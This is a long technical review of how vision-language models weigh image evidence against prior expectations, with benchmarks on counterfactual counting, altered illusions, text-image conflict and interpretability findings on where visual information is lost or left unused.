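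When only the object's pixels were black, the models still answered "yes" in 67% to 94% of cases on POPE, compared with 44% to 84% when the rectangle was black. These answers aren't clearly wrong, because a black patch in the shape of a chair, beside a table, is good evidence of a chair, and even a black rectangle could have a chair behind it. The rectangle also hides the outline and some of the surroundings, which may be why it reduced "yes" answers more.

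After a swap, the right answer is always "no", because something else is plainly visible in the object's place. The six models in this test still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of the pictures.

The original and the edited photograph form a balanced pair, with the same question and surroundings. If we treat the yes rate on the originals as the hit rate and the yes rate on the edited photographs as the false-alarm rate, d′ measures how well a model responds to the object itself.

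| Model | Yes, original object | Yes, swapped object | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 63% | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 50% | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 37% | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 35% | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 34% | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 27% | 2.1 | −0.4 |

All six models clearly responded to the object, but LLaVA's d′ was only half of its value on ordinary POPE questions. In those questions, the surroundings also help to distinguish present objects from absent ones, since chairs are more common in kitchens than on beaches. In the swapped pairs the surroundings are the same, so they can't add to d′. They push both answers towards "yes", which lowers the criterion c, as would any bias from the question. The negative values of c therefore don't show whether the bias towards "yes" comes from the text or from the rest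 of the picture.

The decision margins offer a clue. The supplement gives their averages for objects that were present in the original photographs.

| Picture | Average margin | Corresponding odds of "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 |
| Object's pixels black | 2.20 | 9 to 1 |
| Rectangle black | 1.14 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Object swapped | 1.05 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Completely black | −0.14 | 0.9 to 1 |

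Swapping the object lowered the margin by 3.5, so the object strongly influenced the model even though many answers stayed the same. The margin was still about 1.2 higher for the swapped pictures than for the black ones. This suggests that the surroundings also contributed, since the two margins would be equal if the leaning towards "yes" came from the question alone and a black picture were neutral. But a black picture is evidence against the object, so part of the 1.2 may come from the text prior.

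The ordinary POPE questions about absent objects support the same conclusion. LLaVA answered "yes" to 4% of those questions and to 63% of the questions about swapped pictures, although the object was missing in both cases. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures are 1% and 34%. A general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain such a difference. The swapped pictures originally contained the object, so the rest of the scene still fits it. The editing may also have left traces, such as a shadow or a hand in the wrong position.

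A baseball field is visual evidence for a baseball glove. If someone replaces the glove with another object and the model still reports a glove, it has used the picture, but not the part that the question was about. However, the two sets of questions are about different objects, so the text prior may account for some of the gap. Asking about the same glove with a photograph of a kitchen would help to settle this, because the baseball field couldn't be the reason for a "yes" there.

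## What models say when the image contradicts common knowledge

A photograph of an ordinary dog can't show whether a model counted the legs or recalled the usual number, because both methods give "four". If someone edits in a fifth leg, counting gives "five" and recall still gives "four". Any other number, such as "six", would suggest that the model tried to count and made a mistake. Asking whether a missing object is present is less informative, because the only answers are yes and no, and a model that tends to say yes makes the same errors as one that expects the object in that scene.

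### Scores from 2026

For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows a familiar subject with the usual number of some part, and the other shows it with an unusual number, such as four ears on a rabbit. People checked every pair. The researchers then had 16 models pick the count for each picture from four options, with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

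The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number therefore made up 77% of their errors on altered pictures, compared with about a third if they had picked wrong options at random. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, but each answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which is more reliable than one person's answer.

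Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered pictures. Average accuracy on altered pictures also varied by subject, from 20% for bugs to 82% for housing.

The newest models count well in ordinary pictures. In Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3%. But Claude Sonnet 5 also did well on ordinary pictures, so these scores don't show how the newest models would handle altered pictures.

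The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares original and edited pictures in five domains, with these results for GPT-5:

| Domain | Right, original | Right, edited | Usual answer, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of an object | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |
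| Medicine | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

Counting is the most extreme case. GPT-5 did better on the edited industrial pictures than on the originals, so a conflict with expectation doesn't always lower accuracy. On medical pictures, it had trouble even with the originals, which probably explains some of its errors on the edited ones.

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a wider range of oddities, such as a black banana and a burning ice cube. It has 4,698 questions with five options each. The best closed model scored about 60%, and people scored 96.04%. Some of the questions concern the relative positions of objects and may have no usual answer, so the 36-point gap isn't all due to expectation.

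### The benchmark with the five-legged dog

Vo and colleagues first posted their benchmark in May 2025. Earlier tests often included the expected answer in the question, such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" for a picture in which the cat is smaller. A wrong answer could then come from the wording. Vo and colleagues used neutral questions, such as "Count the legs of this animal", and called the Nike swoosh a "stylized curve".

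One study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 1,392 pictures in seven domains. That total counts each picture three times, once for each size.

| Domain | Alteration | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added to a bird or mammal | 2.1% |
| Logos | Different number of stripes, circles or other elements | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
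| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced in the starting position | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half of them changed so that the right answer reverses | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

Mean accuracy over the seven domains was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had expected. The same models had answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. The illusion questions raise the mean because they have yes-or-no answers, so guessing yields 50%. Without that domain, the mean would be 11.4%. People also made mistakes on the benchmark, scoring between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

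Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on the original pictures and 25.11% on the altered ones. The models said no to about a quarter of the altered pictures and to none of the originals, so they had some sensitivity to the changes but an extreme bias towards yes. Vo and colleagues' conclusion that the models can't tell the two versions apart is therefore too strong.

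Removing or changing the background raised mean counting accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. The share of answers that gave the expected but wrong count fell from 75.70% to 35.12%, while other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. So about half of the answers that no longer followed expectation became correct, and the rest became other wrong answers. The original background had strengthened the expectation, but the models still often miscounted without it.

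Much of this expectation depends on the picture, because a question about "this animal" doesn't reveal the species. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" in their questions with "animal", the results hardly changed. When they blurred everything except the parts the model had to count, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. A test without the image would therefore underestimate the expectation. In the patterned grids, the expectation comes entirely from the picture, since Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, yet 43% of answers still fit the pattern of the surrounding cells.

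On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models used more reasoning tokens, then fell as they used still more, although wrong answers that matched common knowledge kept getting rarer. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to "overthinking", but models may also reason longest about the pictures they find hardest, which would produce the same curve. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and zooming, its accuracy kept rising with time, but it used the tools on only 30% of the questions.

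Later experiments that switched reasoning on or off also had conflicting results. Alzahrani and colleagues turned on the built-in reasoning of four open models, and scores on altered pictures rose by 3.8 points. But when Ma and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step about pictures of rare scenes, its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 43.1%.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 still did badly on the animals, getting 4.6% right and giving the expected wrong answer 94.1% of the time. Two changes to the prompt, one of which was to use aliases, together raised its accuracy to 39.9%. The pictures were the same, so GPT-5.2 must have been able to use more of what they showed than its first answers suggested. The same changes lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy and barely affected Claude Sonnet 4's.

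### Why a perfect score on ordinary pictures doesn't show counting

The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models can recognise a puma and recall how many legs pumas have, but not that they can count the legs in the picture.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares answers on 197 matched pairs of ordinary and altered pictures from the same benchmark. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right number for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. For 131 of the 138 ordinary pictures it got right, it repeated its answer after the edit.

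A repeated answer could still come from either weak vision or an overly strong expectation. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that a model that counts poorly would scatter its errors over many numbers instead of giving the usual one. But the usual number is also a reasonable guess when a model can't make out the legs.

A better test keeps the picture the same and changes the expectation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by placing worked examples before the question, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". Where possible, half of the examples showed ordinary pictures and half altered ones, and every answer occurred equally often. The tasks covered counting, colours, shapes, directions and positions.

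Sixteen examples raised Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. On counting alone, its accuracy rose 29.4 points on altered pictures and fell 6.3 on ordinary ones. If the model couldn't tell the two kinds apart, giving unusual numbers more often would have lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures about as much as it raised it on altered ones. So the model had usable information about the legs, and the examples reduced how much evidence it needed to give an unusual number.

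The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions gained much less. Vo and colleagues had also given models examples, including pumas with five legs, but found no benefit. Some models' output even included doubts about whether the examples were valid.

### Is "four" the rational answer?

Following expectation could be the right policy for a model with imperfect vision. Suppose that one dog in a million has five legs. Suppose also that the evidence the model extracts from the picture is 1,000 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. Bayes' rule then gives

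odds of "four" = prior odds ÷ likelihood ratio = 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 to 1

Given these numbers, "four" is clearly the better answer. The apparent fifth leg is more likely to be a tail or part of a second dog behind the first than a real fifth leg.

The usual reply is that the question concerns this picture, so the frequency of five-legged dogs in nature is the wrong prior. The relevant number is how often a picture shows five legs when someone asks a model to count them. Edited photographs, drawings and the mistakes of image generators make such pictures much more common than five-legged dogs. People also rarely ask about the legs of an ordinary dog, so the question itself hints at something unusual. With the likelihood ratio kept at 1,000, the best answer depends on how common such pictures are:

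| Share of these pictures with five legs | Odds before the image | Odds after the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 for "four" | 1,000 to 1 for "four" |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 for "four" | About even |
| 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 for "four" | 10 to 1 for "five" |
| 1 in 2 | Even | 1,000 to 1 for "five" |

The likelihood ratio also depends on how well the observer sees. If the fifth leg is in plain view, an observer with good vision might get a ratio of a billion to one, and "five" would be the more probable answer even given the prior from nature. This defence of how the model weighs its evidence therefore works only if the model's vision is so poor that it extracts weak evidence from a clear picture.

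The defence is most convincing for missing parts. In ordinary photographs one leg often hides another, so a dog with three visible legs usually has four. The models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested gave the usual number of parts for 64 to 67% of pictures with a part removed and for 22 to 36% of those with a part added. A sensible allowance for hidden parts may explain some of that difference, although the researchers had checked that the edited areas were fully visible.

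If the models were applying a reasonable prior about pictures, a warning should change their answers. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. A Bayesian observer who took "some" to mean one in ten would cut the prior odds against alteration from a million to one to nine to one. The models' accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. They may have understood the warning without applying it to the picture they were shown, but then they weren't using what they had been told rationally. Worked examples had a far larger effect on Qwen3-VL-235B, perhaps because they showed how to answer as well as how common altered pictures were.

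### When a written passage contradicts the image

The conflicts so far have been between an image and general knowledge, but Barua and colleagues gave their four small models a passage that contradicted the image. For the question "What color is the sky?", the passage might describe a grey sky while the photograph shows a blue one. They collected 2,765 such questions about documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes.

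They varied the reliability of each source separately. For the image, they used six levels of blur, from none to very strong. For the passage, they replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the words with random ones. Combining the two gave 36 versions of every question.

For each version, they measured the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer in four conditions: with the question alone (π_0), with the passage added (s_T), with the image added (s_V) and with both. The shift that a source causes on its own counts as its evidence:

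e_T = s_T − π_0 and e_V = s_V − π_0

The model of cue combination then predicts the answer when both sources are present:

joint log-odds = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π_0

The weights β_T and β_V measure how much of the effect each source has on its own remains when the two appear together. Both would be 1 for an ideal observer whose sources are independent. The expectation from the question alone, π_0, is a separate term and is not scaled down.

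Barua and colleagues estimated the two weights for each model and type of picture from the 11 versions in which at most one source was degraded. They then used those weights to predict the answers to other questions in the 25 versions in which both sources were degraded. As measured by R², the formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation in three models' answers and 69% in Gemma3-4B's.

Two other rules predicted the models' answers less well. A rule that the model follows whichever source makes it more confident reached an R² of only 0.45 to 0.61, and adding the evidence without weights gave 0.48 to 0.72. Including a term that let the effect of the passage depend on the image improved the fit by at most 0.001. These models therefore seem to blend the two sources instead of choosing one. The weights also carried over to new kinds of damage, in which the researchers blacked out parts of the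 image and made the passage less relevant.

The formula shows how a model can follow the passage even though it gives the image more weight. Take the question about the sky, with positive numbers favouring grey. Suppose the passage supplies evidence of +6, the image −3 and the question alone −0.5, because skies are usually blue. With a weight of 0.6 on the passage and 0.9 on the image, the total is

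0.6 × 6 + 0.9 × (−3) − 0.5 = +0.4

The model gives "grey" a probability of 60%, although it discounted the passage more heavily than the image. The measurements for Qwen3.5-4B show the same pattern on two of the three kinds of picture:

| Pictures | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Everyday photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
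| Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

A product above 1 means that, on average, the passage contributes more to the answer than the image does. Across all four models, an intact passage, which states its answer outright, supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as a sharp image.

In the earlier *Words or Vision* (2025), Deng, Cao and colleagues reported that vision-language models have a "blind faith in text" when text and image disagree. Barua and colleagues attribute most of this preference to stronger evidence in the text. The models they tested also relied on the passage less as its words became more scrambled, so "blind" is too strong. Some models do overweight text, though. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave it up to 1.45 times the weight of the image.

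The weakness in this explanation is that it measures the "evidence" in a passage by how much the passage shifts the model's own answer, whether or not the passage justifies that shift. A model that accepted every passage would show strong text evidence and could still have balanced weights. So even if the formula shows that a model doesn't favour text when combining the sources, the model may still rely on text more than it should.

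The formula also can't show whether a model looking at the five-legged dog extracts little evidence of the fifth leg or fails to use what it extracts, because both would appear as a small e_V. With no passage, the log-odds are e_V + π_0 by definition, so there is no way to estimate a weight. Barua and colleagues also didn't vary the prior independently, and they propose testing pictures that contradict general knowledge next.

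### Altered optical illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. If a tester enlarges one of the two, they really are unequal, but the picture still looks like the famous illusion. A model that still answers "equal" is probably recalling the textbook answer.

The illusions in the benchmark by Vo and colleagues show that models can answer almost entirely from recall. The five models answered 23.74% of the altered illusions and 50.87% of all illusions correctly. Half of the pictures were originals, so accuracy on those was about 78%. The models thus gave the textbook answer to 78% of the originals and 76% of the altered versions. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.06, which means their answers hardly depended on whether the picture had changed.

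Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, found a similar bias in newer models. Without tools, the models had nearly perfect accuracy on genuine illusions but scored well below chance on altered ones. Wang and Wang suspect the bias comes from the training data, where almost all pictures that look like illusions are genuine.

Gemini Flash models were then given tools for drawing lines and enlarging parts of the picture. In the Hering illusion, straight lines look curved. On altered versions where the lines really were curved, the models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, which made the curve easy to see. They still often reported that the original line was straight, so better tools may help little if models discount what the tools reveal.

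Wang and Wang doubt that models inherit the human susceptibility to illusions. People who fall for the Ebbinghaus illusion say that equal circles are unequal, whereas the models usually answered correctly about the original picture. But *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports a case in which models do make the human error, and warnings in the prompt didn't remove it. The paper suggests that models may have learned the statistics of what people report seeing. Both errors could come from training data, one from descriptions of famous illusions and the other from people's mistaken reports.

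### Each model's own expectations

Vo and colleagues decided in advance which wrong answer would count as expected. That is safe for the number of legs on a dog, but less safe for other subjects. Ma and colleagues found that models often disagree with each other when they answer without the image, and argue that testers have to measure each model's text prior. Models could also answer more than 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without the image. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, some questions hinted at the oddity, and sometimes the model already expected the "unusual" answer. A correct answer in these cases doesn't show that the image overcame an expectation.

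Their own benchmark has 4,500 four-option questions about rare but real scenes, such as water that appears to flow upwards in a magic show. A model therefore has less reason to discount the image than it would with a five-legged dog. Each model first answers without the image. The testers discard the questions it gets right, then count how often it repeats its earlier answer to the rest with the image.

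| Model | Right with the image | Repeats its answer from before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% |

When these models made an error, they gave the same answer as they had without the image nearly nine times in ten. Random errors would match that answer a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options.

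In Ma and colleagues' overall results, larger models are mostly less influenced by prior expectations. The share of repeated answers falls from 63% to 37% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models, and from 52% to 30% in the InternVL3.5 family. The paper's conclusion that larger models are no better at resisting this influence holds only for some categories of question.

They also changed Qwen3-VL-8B's expectations directly by identifying the strongest ones and training the model on sentences about real exceptions to them, written separately from the benchmark. Repeated answers fell from 42.7% to 35.1%, and accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.0%. Because the training used only text, the gain is unlikely to come from better vision.

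## Whether the visual information is present inside the model

When a model answers "four" for a picture of a dog with five legs, information about the fifth leg may have been lost before it reached the language model, or it may have reached the language model without changing the answer. A better vision encoder would help only in the first case.

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacked the visual information or had it and failed to use it, because either could produce the same error. But if the model answers correctly when a question about the same picture is reworded, the information must have been there. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, describes a model that responded almost identically to yes-or-no questions about present and absent objects. When asked which of two objects was in the picture, the model chose correctly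 for 38 of 39 pictures, and for 37 with the options reversed.

If no wording works, however, the information may still be there. Researchers therefore also examine the vectors inside open models.

### Details that the encoder loses

Encoders such as CLIP learn by matching pictures with captions, which rarely mention exact textures or tiny objects. If an encoder produces the same vectors for two pictures, the language model cannot tell them apart. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues traced errors in vision-language models to what such encoders miss. Li and colleagues consider it largely settled that encoders discard precise textures and small objects.

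Developers have since reduced the loss of detail but not eliminated it. They have combined encoders with different strengths and trained new ones, such as SigLIP 2 (2025), to represent the locations of objects better. Some models also allow more visual tokens per image, up to 1,120 in Gemma 4 compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5. At Gemma 4's lowest setting, however, each token covers a much larger part of the image.

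An extra leg in a side view of a dog is a large feature, though, and an encoder should have little trouble with it.

### Redrawing the picture from the model's own vectors

Li and colleagues tested whether three small models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3.5-4B, still represent the leg internally by reconstructing pictures from their internal vectors. All three models had answered correctly for almost none of the altered animals in Vo and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers left the models unchanged and took the vectors at the image's 256 positions after the language model's last layer. A six-layer network converted these vectors into input for an image generator, which drew a new picture.

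They trained the network and the generator only on ordinary photographs. If the training data had included five-legged dogs, the generator could have learned to add a leg whenever it found a slight trace of editing. A generator trained on ordinary animals should tend to draw the usual number of legs when the vectors are unclear, so a fifth leg in the new picture is good evidence of a fifth leg in the vectors. Image generators sometimes add limbs by mistake, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain a match rate above 90%.

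Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. They found the altered number in 97.8% of cases for Gemma and Qwen3.5, and 93.4% for Qwen2.5-VL. In smaller tests with 50 pictures each, between 92% and 98% of the redrawn pictures preserved an altered colour, size or weight relation. Fine textures came out blurred, which is consistent with encoders losing them, but the generator may be partly responsible.

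To produce its answer, the model uses the vectors that earlier layers computed at the image's positions, not these last-layer vectors. But it computes the last-layer vectors from those earlier ones, so any information in the last layer was also available earlier.

The experiment therefore makes it very unlikely that these models lost the visual information about the leg. However, a person counted the legs in the new pictures. The vectors preserve the animal's shape well enough for someone to count five legs, but the model may never have counted them itself.

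### Asking the model to use or ignore the image

Li and colleagues then tested whether models can follow the image on request. They collected 3,049 altered pictures with questions that have one answer based on the picture and another based on general knowledge. They asked each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image. A model earned a point only if it favoured the right answer both times.

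Six models with up to nine billion parameters got an average of 14.7% of the pairs right, meaning they answered correctly under both instructions. They followed the image in 45.7% of cases when told to use it, and ignored it in 68.9% when told to ignore it. If these successes were independent, the models would have got roughly 31% of the pairs right. The actual score was about half that, so they often gave the same answer under both instructions. They tended to give the picture's answer for colour and size even when told to ignore it, and the usual answer for counting, weight and objects' surroundings even when told to look.

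The score rose to 43.4% when a sentence stating the same unusual fact replaced the picture. The models ignored the sentence about as often as the picture (69.5%) but followed it far more often (73.9%). The comparison favours text because the sentence gives the answer outright.

Fine-tuning on 1,136 examples, all from the category about surroundings and similar facts, raised the average score to 52.7%. Models also improved on kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on, but they improved least on counting and weight. If the models already had the count but didn't rely on it, learning to follow the picture should have helped with counting about as much as with colour. More likely, they also had trouble counting the visible legs.

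### A dial between image and expectation

Researchers use activation patching to find where a model resolves such a conflict. They run the model on two inputs, copy some of its internal vectors from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied vectors affect the answer.

Li and colleagues copied vectors at the last position in the prompt between runs with the "use" instruction and runs with the "ignore" instruction. They used the fine-tuned models because the original ones obeyed both instructions too rarely. In each of the six models, the choice between image and expectation depended on a band of at most 12 layers in the middle or upper part of the network.

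They then searched for a single direction, a unit vector u, that controls the choice. Where h is the model's vector at the last position, they replaced it with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

This replaces the component of h along u with a fixed amount c and leaves the rest of h unchanged. One value of c moves the model towards the image and another towards general knowledge.

With this change, the original models scored 37.7% without instructions in the prompt, compared with 14.7% with them. A random direction lowered the score to 5.9%, so the gain depends on the particular direction. Under a stricter rule that requires the exact words of both answers, the score rose from 8.2% to 17.9%.

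A single direction can thus shift a model's reliance on the image. But the researchers trained u for this purpose and set c according to the answer they wanted. Accuracy at following the image rose only from 45.7% to 54.7%, so other factors must explain much of these models' failure to use pictures.

### Blue bananas and blue strawberries

Colour is easier to test than counting because a model can read it directly from the picture. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana.

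The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors. The probes identified the colour with an area under the ROC curve above 0.86 a tenth of the way through each network, and above 0.99 by the middle. They were almost equally confident whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow", so a loss of colour information probably doesn't explain the "yellow" answers.

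The last-layer scores for the two answers did predict which models succeeded, but this is almost true by definition, since the answer depends on those scores.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used patching. Halfway through a run with the blue banana, they replaced the vectors at every position with those from a run with a yellow one. This changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the picture's colour to the usual one. That result is less informative than the breakdown by position, because replacing every vector makes all later layers compute exactly what they would have computed for the yellow banana. Replacing only the image's vectors had 70% to about 100% of the full effect, while replacing only the text's vectors changed at most 2% of answers. At that depth, the colour information that affected the answer was still mostly at the image's positions.

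The models usually used the colour in the picture. At the last layer, that colour scored higher than the usual colour for 58% to 96% of the pictures, depending on the model. The failures were hard to repair. Steering the early layers raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points in three models that started at 84% to 88%. In InternVL2-8B, the best method corrected 14 of about 48 errors and introduced 3 new ones.

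For colour, some models make the opposite error and report what they see when asked what is typical. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The models were right more than 90% of the time with ordinary pictures, but accuracy fell to between 18% and 56% with recoloured ones because they often named the colour in the picture.

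Lietzow and colleagues traced the answers from general knowledge to a small share of the models' attention heads, the units that determine which positions a model draws information from. When they switched off these heads, between 8 and 24 in each model, 68% to 96% of the correct answers about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture. Only 0.8% to 7.5% of the correct answers about the colour in the picture changed.

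In these models, the picture determines the colour in the answer unless particular heads bring in general knowledge. This may not hold for unwanted expectations, because the question asked for general knowledge. The heads that supply it on request may not be the ones that produce "four" when someone asks about the dog in the picture.

### Extractable is not the same as usable

A probe or an image generator is trained to extract information, while the model has only the operations it learned in its own training. A probe can therefore easily find a property that has no effect on the model's answer. The more powerful the extractor, the weaker the evidence that the model itself uses the information. In the extreme case, a separate vision model could extract everything from the raw pixels, which would be no evidence about the language model.

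El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) examined this for counting in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They showed simple pictures of one to nine objects to four models with one to eight billion parameters. They trained one set of probes to predict the true number of objects and another to predict the model's answer. Both sets used the vector at the last text position. The model also produces its answer from this vector, so the test is more relevant than one on the image's positions.

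Most types of probe recovered the true number well, often from earlier layers than the model's answer. But the probes for the true number and those for the answer relied on largely different directions in the same vector, so the true number can be present without lying along the directions that determine the answer. It is then hard to tell whether the model could use the information but doesn't, or can't use it in that form.

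El-Shangiti and colleagues also pushed the vector from the probe's direction for the model's wrong number towards its direction for the true one. This raised accuracy, while pushes in random directions lowered it, so the probe's directions do affect the answer. But the researchers had to know the true number to choose the push, so they may have supplied the answer rather than helped the model use one it already had. Pushing towards a chosen wrong number would be a better control than pushing in a random direction. If the model reported that number just as readily, the push alone would explain the gain.

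Interventions that don't need the right answer are stronger evidence. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained a detector to predict from a model's internal vectors when the model had miscounted. Asking the model again only when the detector predicted an error raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points. The detector may partly be recognising difficult pictures, such as those with many objects, rather than errors, but it doesn't need the true count when in use. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) highlighted the image regions that a model's own deeper layers attended to, which raised accuracy in four families of models without further training.

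Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found a similar gap on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. Whole models often performed near chance, although a direct readout of their vision encoders did far better. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder readout, so the information was not lost between layers. Automatically adjusting the prompt helped only a little. Fine-tuning the language model alone improved the results more than fine-tuning any other part alone.

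This is good evidence that the encoder wasn't the main obstacle. It also suggests that the language model had to learn to match points, since a model that already could would have needed only the right prompt.

Names appear to help models use visual information. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models do much better with things that have a name than with things that don't, even when probes find enough information about both inside the model. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

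A model may also recognise what an image shows too late to recall facts about it. To say who painted a picture, a model must first recognise the painting and then recall the artist. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, in *Too Late to Recall*, argue that this two-step process explains why many vision-language models recall facts less well from images than their language models do from text. If recognition happens only in the later layers, the layers that retrieve such facts have already run.

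### Passing every check and still answering wrongly

Asking about each visual cue separately can test for non-use without examining the model's internals. *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, from September 2026, has models complete captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In the picture, the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball, but the caption's wording suggests volleyball. The models also answer simple questions about whether someone is playing soccer, whether the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball, and whether the reverse is true.

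Some models passed all these checks and still completed the caption wrongly. This was uncommon even when the text prior was very strong, meaning that without the image the model preferred its wrong word to the right one by at least 99 to 1. After passing every check, the five models were right 89.9% to 95.6% of the time when the prior was this strong, and 92.6% to 98.3% of the time when it was weaker. The largest difference, 7.8 points, comes from about ten errors in one group and one in the other.

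The researchers also weakened the prior by making small changes to the captions, such as replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her". Some completions changed while the answers to the checks stayed the same. The researchers selected the examples for this purpose, so the test shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Much more often, a model that kept its wrong word had also failed a check. In such cases, the four models in this comparison passed the questions about the wrong pairing, such as whether the women were playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time, compared with 64% to 93% for the other checks. The models may not have worked out who was playing what, or they may have been biased towards answering "yes", which is correct for every check except the questions about the wrong pairing.

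### An internal cause of saying yes

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, looked for the source of the yes-bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The tokens before the image include a start marker and the system prompt's general instructions. Earlier studies found that these tokens often receive more than 70% of a model's attention, although they contain nothing about the picture or the question.

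Chan and colleagues removed all of this attention in the last eight of the model's 32 layers and divided it between the image and the question. On NaturalBench, the share of yes answers fell from 86% to 67%, and the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 22% to 35%. Removing the attention without reassigning it had little effect.

Giving the freed attention to the question worked better than giving it all to the image. On HallusionBench, which includes illusions and reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 58.0% when the question received the attention and to 51.5% when the image did. This suggests that the model didn't answer yes because it attended too little to the image, since giving the image all the freed attention should then have worked best.

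Chan and colleagues suggest that attention to the early tokens makes the model rely on a coarse summary of the picture and the question. They base this partly on results that got worse, such as MME. Signal detection theory offers a simpler explanation. The table gives accuracy before and after attention was divided between image and question, with d′ and c calculated from the published accuracy and yes rates.

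| Test | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench, yes or no | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.0 → 0.9 | −1.2 → −0.5 |
| Winoground | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.8 → 0.5 | −1.8 → −0.7 |
| POPE, adversarial | 82.2% → 85.1% | 1.9 → 2.1 | −0.3 → 0.2 |
| POPE, random | 90.4% → 88.7% | 2.6 → 2.7 | 0.0 → 0.5 |
| MME | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.7 → 1.6 | 0.3 → 0.7 |

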